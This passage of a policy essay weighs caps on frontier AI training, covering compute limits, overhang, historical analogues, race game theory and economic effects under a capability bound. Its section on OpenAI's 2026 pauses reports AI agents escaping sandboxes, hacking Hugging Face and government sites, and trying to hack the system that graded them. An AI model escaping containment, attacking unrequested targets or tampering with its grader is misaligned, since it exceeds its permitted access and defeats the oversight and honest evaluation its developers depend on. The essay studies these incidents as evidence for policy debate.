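Developers can also copy much of a strong model's ability into a smaller one by training the small model on the strong one's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT and took about 3% of the computing to train. MIRI's definition of a training run covers only computing that adjusts a model's weights, so the computing a large model uses to write the answers might not count toward the limit. Inspectors could still refuse permission for a run above 10²² FLOP that used those answers.

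Under a worldwide limit, the leading developers would have no stronger model to copy, so distillation would do more to spread existing abilities than to improve the best models. This spread would be dangerous if those abilities included breaking into a well-defended network.

The last way around a limit is to run more copies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that better methods alone cut the price of a given level of capability 3.22-fold a year for open-weight models, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. At that rate, the gain over four years is a factor of about 107, so a data center that could run 10,000 copies of a model in 2026 could run about a million equally capable ones on the same chips in 2030. The ends of the interval give 56,000 and about 20 million copies.

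For many customers, a million adequate assistants are worth more than one brilliant one. They could cover every hospital billing office in a country. Several copies can also solve problems that a single copy can't solve reliably. If an assistant fixes a type of fault one time in five, ten copies working independently will produce at least one good fix 89% of the time, and the hospital can use its tests to identify it. This works less well if the copies all make the same mistake, and not at all if nobody can tell which answer is right.

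Running many copies of a model also has limits. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that even with millions of automated researchers, progress may depend on how well they can divide their work and combine the results. A hundred agents can test a hundred ideas at once, but they can't finish a three-month experiment in a day. More copies therefore seem likely to make routine work very cheap well before they make up for the lack of a better model, although plenty of the work in AI research is routine.

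### What builds up behind a limit

Every way of slowing AI creates an overhang, meaning something developers hold back now and can use later. A cap on capability leaves training methods unused, and Larsen and colleagues point out that other rules create an overhang too. If a rule moves chips from research to other work, a company can move them back. If a rule delays the release of finished models, the company has a stronger model than anyone outside the company has seen.

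Developers can use better methods while a limit on training compute lasts, so the limit mostly just lets chips accumulate. At the growth rates for hardware and spending in *From AGI to ASI*, the world would have about 14 times as much computing power after two years. If the limit then ended, the largest training runs could grow by a similar factor almost at once. MIRI's draft addresses this by allowing the United States and China to restrict how many AI chips the world makes each year.

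Delay can still be worthwhile. If a limit held from 2027 to 2029 and companies then made up all the lost ground in six months, people would get two extra years with the models of 2027, followed by two and a half years' worth of progress in half a year. By Larsen and colleagues' reasoning, this is worse than no limit only if the fast period does more harm than the extra time does good, and the fast period may never come if governments keep the limit in place or raise it gradually. But if most of the danger comes from models far beyond those of 2027, the extra two years help only to the extent that people use them to prepare, for example by improving security against theft or learning to monitor AI agents.

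The AI Futures Project notes that international limits could last much longer than national ones and would therefore let more "dry tinder", such as idle chips, build up. Its plan for an international deal includes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction, to make a sudden return to racing less attractive.

### Dividing the computing power instead

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed rules for how American companies divide their computing power, with no fixed limit on the size of a training run. In the simplest version, a temporary pause, companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. A longer-lasting version would require them to use at least 70% for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. A company with 100,000 chips could use up to 5,000 of them to work on its next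 model.

Because safety research and capability research are hard to tell apart, companies would have to publish the code and results from the 25%, with a few exceptions. A company that used those chips to find a better training method would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough that misusing all of it would do little harm, and raise the minimum once the rules worked. Even then, the project assumes in its model that the safety work would help capability as much as another 5% of the chips would.

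The customers' share has loopholes too. A company could sell computing time to an outside firm that generates training data with it and sells the data back, or it could train on its customers' conversations. The scheme would forbid both, and auditors with the same access as employees would check for violations.

This proposal does more for tools than any of the others. The makers of the 2030 assistant would have a large and growing supply of computing power that AI companies could not use for anything else, which should push prices down. But capability would still rise, because a fixed share of a growing total also grows. If a company's computing power grew 3.75-fold a year, in line with hardware and spending, then in about two years and three months its 5% would equal all the computing power it has today. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure capability, perhaps with Epoch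 AI's index, and adjust the shares as capability rose.

It also argues that fixed shares provide most of their extra time too early, while models are still fairly weak. Time is more useful later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the models can help with safety research. One of its alternatives would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. That would slow progress less at first and more as the models improved, though auditors would again have to decide what counts as AI research.

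## Could companies and governments hold the line?

A cap on perplexity, computing power or capability works only while everyone able to break it either chooses not to or expects to get caught. Governments have tried to cap parts of other technologies, and some of those caps lasted for decades while the permitted uses kept improving.

### Warships, uranium and embryos

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could hardly afford. In February 1922, they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new battleship could weigh more than 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore over 16 inches. This part of the treaty worked fairly well. Apart from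 two ships the treaty allowed Britain, the three largest navies started no new battleships until 1937.

The five countries put their effort into other ships instead. The treaty didn't limit the number of smaller warships, as long as each stayed within 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, so all five built heavy cruisers close to those limits. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers were well over the weight limit, and the treaty provided no inspectors. The treaty also let countries finish some forbidden capital ships as aircraft carriers, and two of the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 had started out that way. Another treaty limited cruisers in 1930, but Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the system, and the limits on fleet size ended in 1936.

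The battleship limit lasted about 14 years, while naval power kept growing through a kind of ship whose importance few people understood in 1922. A cap on pretraining would similarly leave developers free to increase AI capability through reinforcement learning.

Limits on enriched uranium have lasted longer. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3–5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. They may still run power stations and make fuel. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

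American nuclear reactors became much more dependable while their fuel stayed at or below about 5% enrichment. They produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by 2002, mostly because operators spent less time on repairs and refueling. This is the closest historical match to the 2030 coding assistant, which would have to become more useful while the model inside it stayed the same.

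A country that makes reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment work needed to make material for a bomb. Enrichment removes unwanted atoms, and most of them are removed in the early stages. By the standard formula, a plant that leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste has done about two-thirds of the work of reaching weapons-grade 90% when its uranium reaches the 4% used in reactor fuel. At 20% it has done about 90% of the work, and at 60% about 98%.

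An AI company just below a cap, with idle chips and unused training methods, might be able to cross it quickly once the agreement broke down, as Iran did with its limit on uranium enrichment. Iran agreed in 2015 to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%. The United States left that agreement in 2018, Iran passed the limit in July 2019, and by April 2021 it was enriching to 60%. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025.

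In gene editing, the line separates two uses of the same tool. Doctors can edit a patient's body cells without the patient's children inheriting the changes, but if they edit an embryo, the resulting person's children can inherit them. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 agreed it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until the method was safe and society broadly approved.

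In November 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists in China and elsewhere condemned him, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such experiments a specific crime. More than 70 countries now prohibit them.

Gene therapy continued to advance after the breach. In 2023 Britain and the United States approved Casgevy, a treatment for sickle-cell disease that edits a patient's own blood stem cells with CRISPR, the tool that He had used. The restraint has held since the breach, although many laboratories have the equipment to break it. One reason is that few people would gain much from embryo editing, since most parents who carry a genetic disease can have embryos screened instead. That may change, as American startups were raising money for research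 on embryo editing by 2025.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, AI Impacts, 2022) lists many other technologies that people held back out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year. Grace infers that economic forces are weaker than people tend to think, and notes that countries with quite different cultures often became cautious about the same things without signing an agreement.

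Her list is good evidence against the idea that people build every valuable technology as fast as they can. It is weaker evidence that a cap on AI would hold, because it leaves out the limits that failed. Many of the examples are also delays rather than caps. Nuclear power grew more slowly than it might have, but nobody held it at a fixed level.

### Why AI is harder to hold

In all three historical cases, the forbidden thing was worth little to ordinary customers. There was no commercial market for 50,000-ton battleships, and power stations had no use for bomb-grade uranium. AI customers, however, pay a great deal for capability itself. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors about a possible market of $30 trillion.

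AI is also much easier to copy than uranium enrichment technology. In the 1970s, the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he worked for a supplier to the enrichment industry. Even with the designs, Pakistan needed years to build and run thousands of delicate machines. Someone who stole the weights of a finished AI model could run the model the same day on a few rented chips.

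The number of developers matters too. Five countries had nearly all the world's large warships, and each knew roughly what the others were building. Only a few companies can train a frontier model today, but that number grows as methods improve. A battleship also took about three years to build in an open shipyard, so the other signatories had time to respond to a breach. A company can train a stronger model in months in an existing data center.

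One advantage for AI limits is that training still needs large numbers of chips from a very short supply chain, which inspectors can track. But while nuclear inspectors can measure uranium enrichment from a speck of dust, there is no comparable test for a model's capability.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice in 2026, both times after its agents had broken out of their test environments.

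In July, OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment for testing, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. On July 20, according to The Next Web, OpenAI shut down the service that its training runs used to execute code. Reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release stopped for two weeks. The pause covered only some aspects of training (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

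Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI stopped its research models from doing any work that involved running code or using tools with internet access, then assessed individual jobs before letting them resume. In August a significant number of jobs, including a major training run, were still waiting for more secure computers. Even so, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, about six weeks after the shutdown.

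Despite the security upgrades, agents got out of a secure sandbox again on the weekend before September 26, Kahn reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). On Friday, September 25, OpenAI also disclosed that agents searching federal government websites over the summer had acted in unexpected ways. A few hours later, it paused training of its latest models, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Altman and Brockman later said the pause covered training and testing of the company's most capable models and came "at a real competitive cost".

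*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 28, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so OpenAI must have resumed testing its most capable models in less than two months, and probably sooner, because it also had to prepare the release.

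These decisions are evidence that a leading company will give up revenue when something has visibly gone wrong. They are much weaker evidence that it would stay below a capability limit for years while everything seemed to be going well. The pauses were also short compared with the pace of progress. If every developer had stopped for a full month, the best models' time horizons would have taken 13 months to grow tenfold instead of 12. Also, when OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, most of the freed computing power went to its other models.

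### A letter, a plan and an accord

In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, which asked the American government to pace AI development. One of them, Pachocki, wrote in his September essay *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed, and he wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce those standards.

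Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls "pacing" the milder term and notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Both were releasing some models to selected partners first and delaying others.

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explains what changed his mind. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By summer 2026, AI was speeding up AI research, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's computing, causing hundreds of billions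 of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside the companies, and Anthropic committed to admitting them immediately. He also proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. An agreement among companies is legally harder because competition law may prohibit rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei says some kinds of coordination would need government support.

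He also thinks competition can reward caution. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for outside audits or better security, which are a small burden compared with a hiring advantage. A capability cap would require a company to hold back its main product, and recruits who want to work on the strongest models might prefer a company that refused to adopt one.

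Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed Amodei's plan. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that is winning. A slowdown could protect the leader's position just as it prepares to sell shares to the public. That is a good reason to have someone else write and enforce the rule, but not a reason to think the rule is wrong, because a leader also gives up the most if it stops while others catch up.

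On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on what they called "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the White House meeting, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

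The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although the White House was considering giving it legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing yourself. A company could keep all of these commitments while making its models more capable as fast as it liked. The accord's audits could still be useful for a later cap, because Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and a cap would need such evaluators to verify it.

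### A game with two players

People often describe the competition as an arms race that is too risky for anyone to leave. Grace tests this with simple two-player games. In the ordinary arms race, a player gives up one unit to build weapons, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. Building is then the better choice whatever the other player does, so both build, and each ends up one unit poorer with no advantage.

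She then adds the danger from AI itself. Suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs both players ten units. The average results are:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 0, B 0 | A −10, B −1 |
| A builds | A −1, B −10 | A −6, B −6 |

A player who builds alone loses one unit and has equal chances of losing or gaining ten more, for an average of −1. Each player does best by matching the other, since holding back when the other holds back yields 0 rather than −1, and building when the other builds yields −6 rather than −10. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

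The chance of disaster, p, determines which game the players are in. With Grace's other numbers unchanged, each player gets on average

$$\text{building alone} = 9 - 20p, \qquad \text{both building} = -1 - 10p$$

A player who holds back gets 0 if the other does too and −10 if the other builds. If the chance of disaster is below 45%, building is better whatever the other player does, as in an ordinary arms race. Above 90%, holding back is always better. Between 45% and 90%, the outcome depends on what each player expects the other to do.

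The 45% threshold assumes that extinction is no worse than losing the race. It looks discouraging because few governments believe the danger is that high, but it falls if extinction counts as worse. If extinction had a payoff of −100 and losing still had a payoff of −10, building alone would be worth 9 − 110p, and the arms race would end at a risk of about 8%. In 2022, Grace put the median machine-learning researcher's estimate of the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10%. So two governments could agree about the probability and still play different games, because one sees defeat by a rival as nearly as bad as extinction.

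The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, gives an example with two countries. If one country rushes to build superintelligence alone, it faces a 50% chance of extinction. If its rival gets there first, the chance is 60%, and if neither rushes, it is 10%. Let a world led by the first country be worth 1, extinction 0, and a world led by the rival v. Suppose also that going slowly leads to something halfway between the two surviving worlds. If the rival holds back, the first country should do the same when

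$$0.9 \times \frac{1 + v}{2} > 0.5, \qquad \text{or } v > 0.11$$

It should therefore hold back unless it thinks a world led by its rival would be less than about a ninth as good as one it leads itself. Someone might believe that if they expect the rival to impose a permanent dictatorship, but probably not if they expect ordinary foreign domination.

### Trust, fear and a lead

Verification makes each player more confident that the other will hold back. In Grace's game, if the chance of disaster is 50%, a player should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will too. Inspectors who catch most secret projects could provide that confidence without the players trusting each other any more than before, while promises without inspection could provide it only if the players already trusted each other.

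When both players fear disaster, each needs less confidence that the other will hold back. If both put the chance of disaster at 70%, each should hold back once it is about 29% sure the other will too. But if A puts the chance at 70% and B puts it at 10%, B builds regardless of what A does, and A, knowing this, builds too. Carlsmith warns that real competition can be worse than either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because a player who doesn't believe in the danger may not want a deal that slows everyone down.

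He also warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling. If American officials announce that China will certainly race, they give Chinese officials a reason to race, and if China then does, the prediction seems to have been right. In a stag hunt, credible signals of restraint can make cooperation more likely.

A developer with a lead can slow down alone, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". If it is six months ahead, it can spend up to six extra months on safety before anyone catches up. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about threefold in that time. But OpenAI and Anthropic currently have almost no lead over each other. An American law could slow both at once and let the country use whatever lead it has over China to work on safety. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about such laws because governments already require detailed safety cases for nuclear power and commercial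 flight.

Holding back can make sense even when the other side is racing. In a more detailed model by Grace, the opponent spends nothing on safety, and half the benefit of the player's safety work reaches the opponent. Grace assumes that unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing disaster and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The player's best choice is still to put everything into safety and let the opponent finish first, because losing to an opponent whose system is halfway to safe is better than an even chance of winning with an unsafe one. Grace doesn't think the model is very good, and the result depends heavily on how much safety work is shared. A government that keeps its safety research secret would lose most of this benefit.

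### What the governments want

The American and Chinese governments have taken small steps toward verification and shared fear. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But Trump rejected calls for broader cooperation soon afterward, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A hotline can stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it can't show either country what the other is training.

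Chinese officials have become more willing to talk about extreme risks. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November 2026 essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. These statements don't commit China to a cap, but they make it harder to argue that Beijing will certainly dismiss the danger.

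The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters reported on December 4 that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month over agents that escaped testing and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think an exemption for research prevents the Commission from regulating such tests. If they are right, the EU could keep a forbidden model off the market, but its maker could still use it internally to build the next one.

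In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight. Altman had told the Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. The UN can give governments a place to negotiate, but it cannot make the United States or China accept inspectors.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The two largest powers did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits.

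### Open-weight models a few months behind

The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading closed ones. That gap limits how long an American cap could work without China. Suppose the gap is six months and American companies stop at their late-2026 level. If the open-weight developers kept their pace, anyone could download an equally capable model by mid-2027, and a stronger one soon afterward. American companies would then lose customers to models that no American regulator could control.

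Open-weight developers might slow down once they caught up with closed models, because many of them could no longer learn from a stronger model's answers. But they would already have reached the capability limit by then.

Publishing a model's weights can't be undone. A government can order a company to switch off a model that runs in the company's own data centers, but it can't recall copies from thousands of private computers. People who download a model can also remove its safety training and train it further. A cap would therefore have to stop an open-weight developer before release. That is possible while training needs a large data center, and enforcement would depend mainly on the government of the country where the data center is.

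Open-weight models below the line would be very useful. A hospital could run an open coding assistant on its own computers without sending patients' bills to an outside company, and competition from free models would keep prices down. Regulators could allow this by restricting the release of weights only above a certain capability. They would have to set that threshold low enough to allow for later improvements by users, since better software and cheap post-training can raise a model's performance long after its release, when no one can withdraw it.

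### The price of restraint

Carlsmith argues for restraint because making the next generation of AI safe may take longer than competition allows. If it does, developers will fail, and people may not survive the failure. He says that opponents who accept this as a realistic possibility but reject any serious slowdown are in effect planning to die if it happens. AI systems that do safety research would help, but they would also need time. He therefore wants governments to build the capacity now to slow development if the evidence of danger gets stronger.

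Carlsmith's argument depends on using the extra time well. A government that banned all advanced AI work would also ban the experiments that could show when it was safe to continue. He thinks a good regime probably has to allow some safety research and eventually approve new systems, and he disagrees with people who want to give up technical safety work and campaign almost exclusively for restraint.

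The regime is also dangerous because someone has to decide who may work with the most capable models, and the people they choose will have tools that nobody else has. Carlsmith's main worries about international restraint are that it would concentrate power in this way, and that democracies might unwisely give up ground to authoritarian states. He also mentions the buildup of unused progress, and a public backlash if governments impose a clumsy limit that costs a lot and makes nobody safer.

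He still thinks even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference. But he accepts that the particular limits governments can agree on could do more harm than good, even while AI still poses a serious risk. One example might be a treaty that let two governments keep secret frontier projects while banning everyone else's. It could slow AI considerably, but it would leave those two governments to watch each other.

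## What would life be like under a bound?

If general capability stopped rising in late 2026, AI would still change work and daily life for years, because most organizations have barely started to use existing models.

### Why the effects would keep growing

A review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, uses law firms to illustrate Narayanan and Kapoor's three stages. Training a new language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* divide diffusion into early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps with AI, and a later stage in which people adapt to what the technology can do. A bound would stop only the invention of more capable general models.

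The largest gains often come at the end of this chain. When factories switched from steam to electricity, many owners put one big motor where the steam engine had been and kept the old shafts and belts. They gained far more decades later, once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. Personal computers also disappointed economists for years. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026) traces much of America's productivity revival in the 1990s to retailers, which used computers to change how they moved and stocked goods.

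If a hospital's 2030 coding assistant writes a billing change in an afternoon but three committees take six weeks to approve it, the hospital has saved a few days out of seven weeks. It will gain much more by redesigning the approvals, which doesn't require a better model.

Few organizations have got that far. The Nightly cites a study in which executives used AI for about 1.5 hours a week and nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in productivity. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites census surveys from late 2025 in which 18% of American firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI. Those firms used it for few tasks, so Korinek and colleagues assume that in mid-2026 people were using AI for about 10% of the work it could affect.

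Steve Newman wrote in Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* in late 2024 that if companies stopped developing models that day, people would spend a decade finding all the applications of the models they already had. Mollick has said much the same about absorbing existing models. Newman was guessing at the length of time, but he wrote before coding agents came into wide use, so there is more to absorb now.

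Falling prices would also make more uses of AI worthwhile. Suppose having a model check a hospital bill for errors costs 50 cents and saves 20 cents on average. Nobody would buy it. If the cost of running a model of fixed ability keeps falling by about two-thirds each year, the same check would cost about 17 cents a year later, less than it saves.

Adoption might even speed up after a stop. A hospital that expects a much better system next year has a reason to put off reorganizing its billing office around this year's, and a stop would remove that reason.

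AI also seems to spread faster than older technologies. Anthropic's January 2026 report on how people use its Claude models estimated that differences in use per person between American states would mostly disappear within two to five years. Research it cites found that jobs tied to earlier technologies took around 50 years to spread across the country. The estimate uses only three months of data, though, and a person can start using a chatbot much more easily than a hospital can reorganize its work around AI.

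### How much could existing models add?

In November 2025, Anthropic estimated the effect of its current models on the American economy if they never improved. It took 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long a professional would have needed for each task without AI, and how long the task took with it. On average the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours, and AI cut the time by about 80%. Anthropic then matched the tasks to occupations and added up the gains with Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics:

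$$\text{gain in labor productivity} \approx \sum_i s_i \,\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{time without AI}_i}{\text{time with AI}_i}\right)$$

Here s is each task's share of the country's wages. Tasks that hardly appeared in the conversations were assumed to get no faster. If every employer adopted the models over ten years, output per hour would grow by an extra 1.8% a year, roughly doubling its recent growth rate.

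Even modest yearly gains add up. An extra 1% of growth a year for ten years makes a country about 10% richer than it would have been (1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.105). An extra 1.8% a year makes it about 20% richer.

The 80% figure is the weakest part of this estimate because Claude could not see the time people spent afterward checking and correcting its work. Controlled trials have found smaller savings, between 14% and 56%, and in some cases AI slowed people down. Claude's estimates of how long tasks take are also rough. On 1,000 real software tasks, they had a correlation of 0.44 with the true times, only slightly below the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates.

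In January, Anthropic made two corrections. It scaled each task's gain by how often Claude succeeded at it, which lowered its estimate of the extra growth from 1.8 points a year to between 1.0 and 1.2. It then allowed for bottlenecks, which lowered the estimate to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Bottlenecks matter because the basic method assumes that people do more of whatever gets faster. Claude estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. If AI makes that part five times as fast, the formula gives a gain of 0.23 × ln 5, or 0.37, which is about 45% more output. But if every program still needs the same mix of coding, testing and meetings, work that took 100 hours now takes about 82 (77 plus a fifth of 23), and output rises by only 22%.

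The estimate also depends on which rare tasks are included. Anthropic counted only tasks that made up at least 0.02% of conversations, and chose that cut-off because it reproduced the earlier result. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times in a million conversations would have given about 5 points a year.

Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, used the same theorem and got a far smaller figure. In an article for Fortune that year, he estimated that AI could meaningfully affect only 4.6% of tasks in the American economy within a decade. He multiplied this by an average gain of about 14% and got a 0.66% increase in total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) over the ten years. His paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* treats that figure as an upper limit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’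 AI discourse*, reports that by June 2026 Acemoglu's estimate was 0.55%, with about 5% of tasks automated profitably and GDP 1–1.5% higher.

Most of the gap between Acemoglu's and Anthropic's estimates comes from the gain they assume per task. Anthropic's total implies that AI helps with roughly 11% of paid work, a little more than twice Acemoglu's share, but Anthropic also assumes that AI makes that work about five times as fast. Korinek and colleagues assume an intermediate gain, based on field trials and the experience of leading firms, with AI letting people finish tasks 35% to 57% faster. Using those speeds in Anthropic's calculation would cut the extra growth to between 0.3 and 0.5 percentage points a year.

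| Assumptions | Extra growth a year | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's tasks and savings, June 2026 | about 0.1 points | 1–1.5% higher |
| Tasks people bring to Claude, with gains like those in trials | 0.3–0.5 points | 3–5% higher |
| Claude's estimated gains, less failures and bottlenecks | 0.6–0.8 points | 6–8% higher |
| Claude's estimated gains, less failures | 1.0–1.2 points | 10–13% higher |
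| Claude's estimated gains at face value | 1.8 points | 20% higher |

All the inputs behind this table come from models weaker than those of late 2026. Newer models succeed more often, which shrinks the correction for failures, and they can take on longer tasks, which increases the share of work they affect. Acemoglu's 5% estimate of that share already looks low. Korinek and colleagues put it at 14%, using data on what people do with Claude, though people can use AI for a task without saving money on it. Anthropic's method also leaves out companies reorganizing and people getting better at using the tools, both of which could continue under a bound. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic found that experienced users attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to succeed at them.

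With the lowest mid-2026 values in Korinek and colleagues' model, wider use of the same AI models could make the productivity gain ten times as large. The gain depends on the product of three numbers: the share of work AI can affect (0.14), the fraction of that work people actually do with it (0.10), and the gain each time they use it (0.30). The product is 0.0042, and it would be 0.042 if people used AI for all of the affected work.

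That would take far longer than the few years the model covers. In the scenario closest to a bound, the gain per task stays fixed while the share of tasks affected by AI rises to 20% and AI use doubles to 20% by 2030. GDP is then 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, and unemployment is 0.1 percentage points higher.

### Productivity and jobs in 2026

An effect this small is hard to see in national statistics. Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*, reports that by many measures productivity growth had barely moved in recent years, and that it slowed in the first quarter of 2026. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, reads a large upward revision to the American data in March as an early sign of gains from AI. Neither is strong evidence, because productivity figures vary from quarter to quarter by more than AI has probably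 added so far.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied records from America's largest payroll company in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were mostly in occupations where AI does the work instead of helping a person do it. The decline remained when they excluded technology companies, so a slump in that industry doesn't fully explain it.

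Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs but were not losing their jobs any faster. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment.

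Other researchers have found no clear effect on employment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared new graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. Unemployment among the new graduates did not rise significantly in summer 2026, even counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking. In October the Yale Budget Lab also saw no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

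These findings conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who can't get a programming job and becomes a shop manager lowers the number of young programmers without adding to unemployment. Some professions have probably become harder to enter, but the effect is still too small to change the national figures.

A squeeze like that could continue for years under a bound without mass layoffs. If a tenth of a company's programmers leave each year and it doesn't replace them, it will have 41% fewer after five years without dismissing anyone. People who lose this kind of work don't easily move to other kinds. Korinek and colleagues found that only about 10% of unemployed managers and professionals who get a new job take one outside office and professional work, compared with 28% of sales and office workers.

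### A world of capable, ordinary AI

The most detailed attempt to imagine life under a bound is a work of fiction, *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025), in which AI becomes reliable enough for most jobs but never gets as clever as the cleverest people. Its stated aim is to show a plausible future, rather than predict the exact one, so that people can prepare for its dangers.

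In the story, about 4% of people are still smarter than the best models in 2027, and that hardly changes afterward. This limit doesn't protect anyone's job, because most work doesn't require exceptional intelligence. Companies stop hiring office workers, then humanoid robots arrive, and a quarter of the workforce is unemployed by the end of 2029. The American government pays every adult $1,000 a month. People spend most of their free time on a social network that generates whatever videos and artificial friends will hold their attention. By 2035 nobody is starving and superintelligence still hasn't been built, but a few companies hold most of the power.

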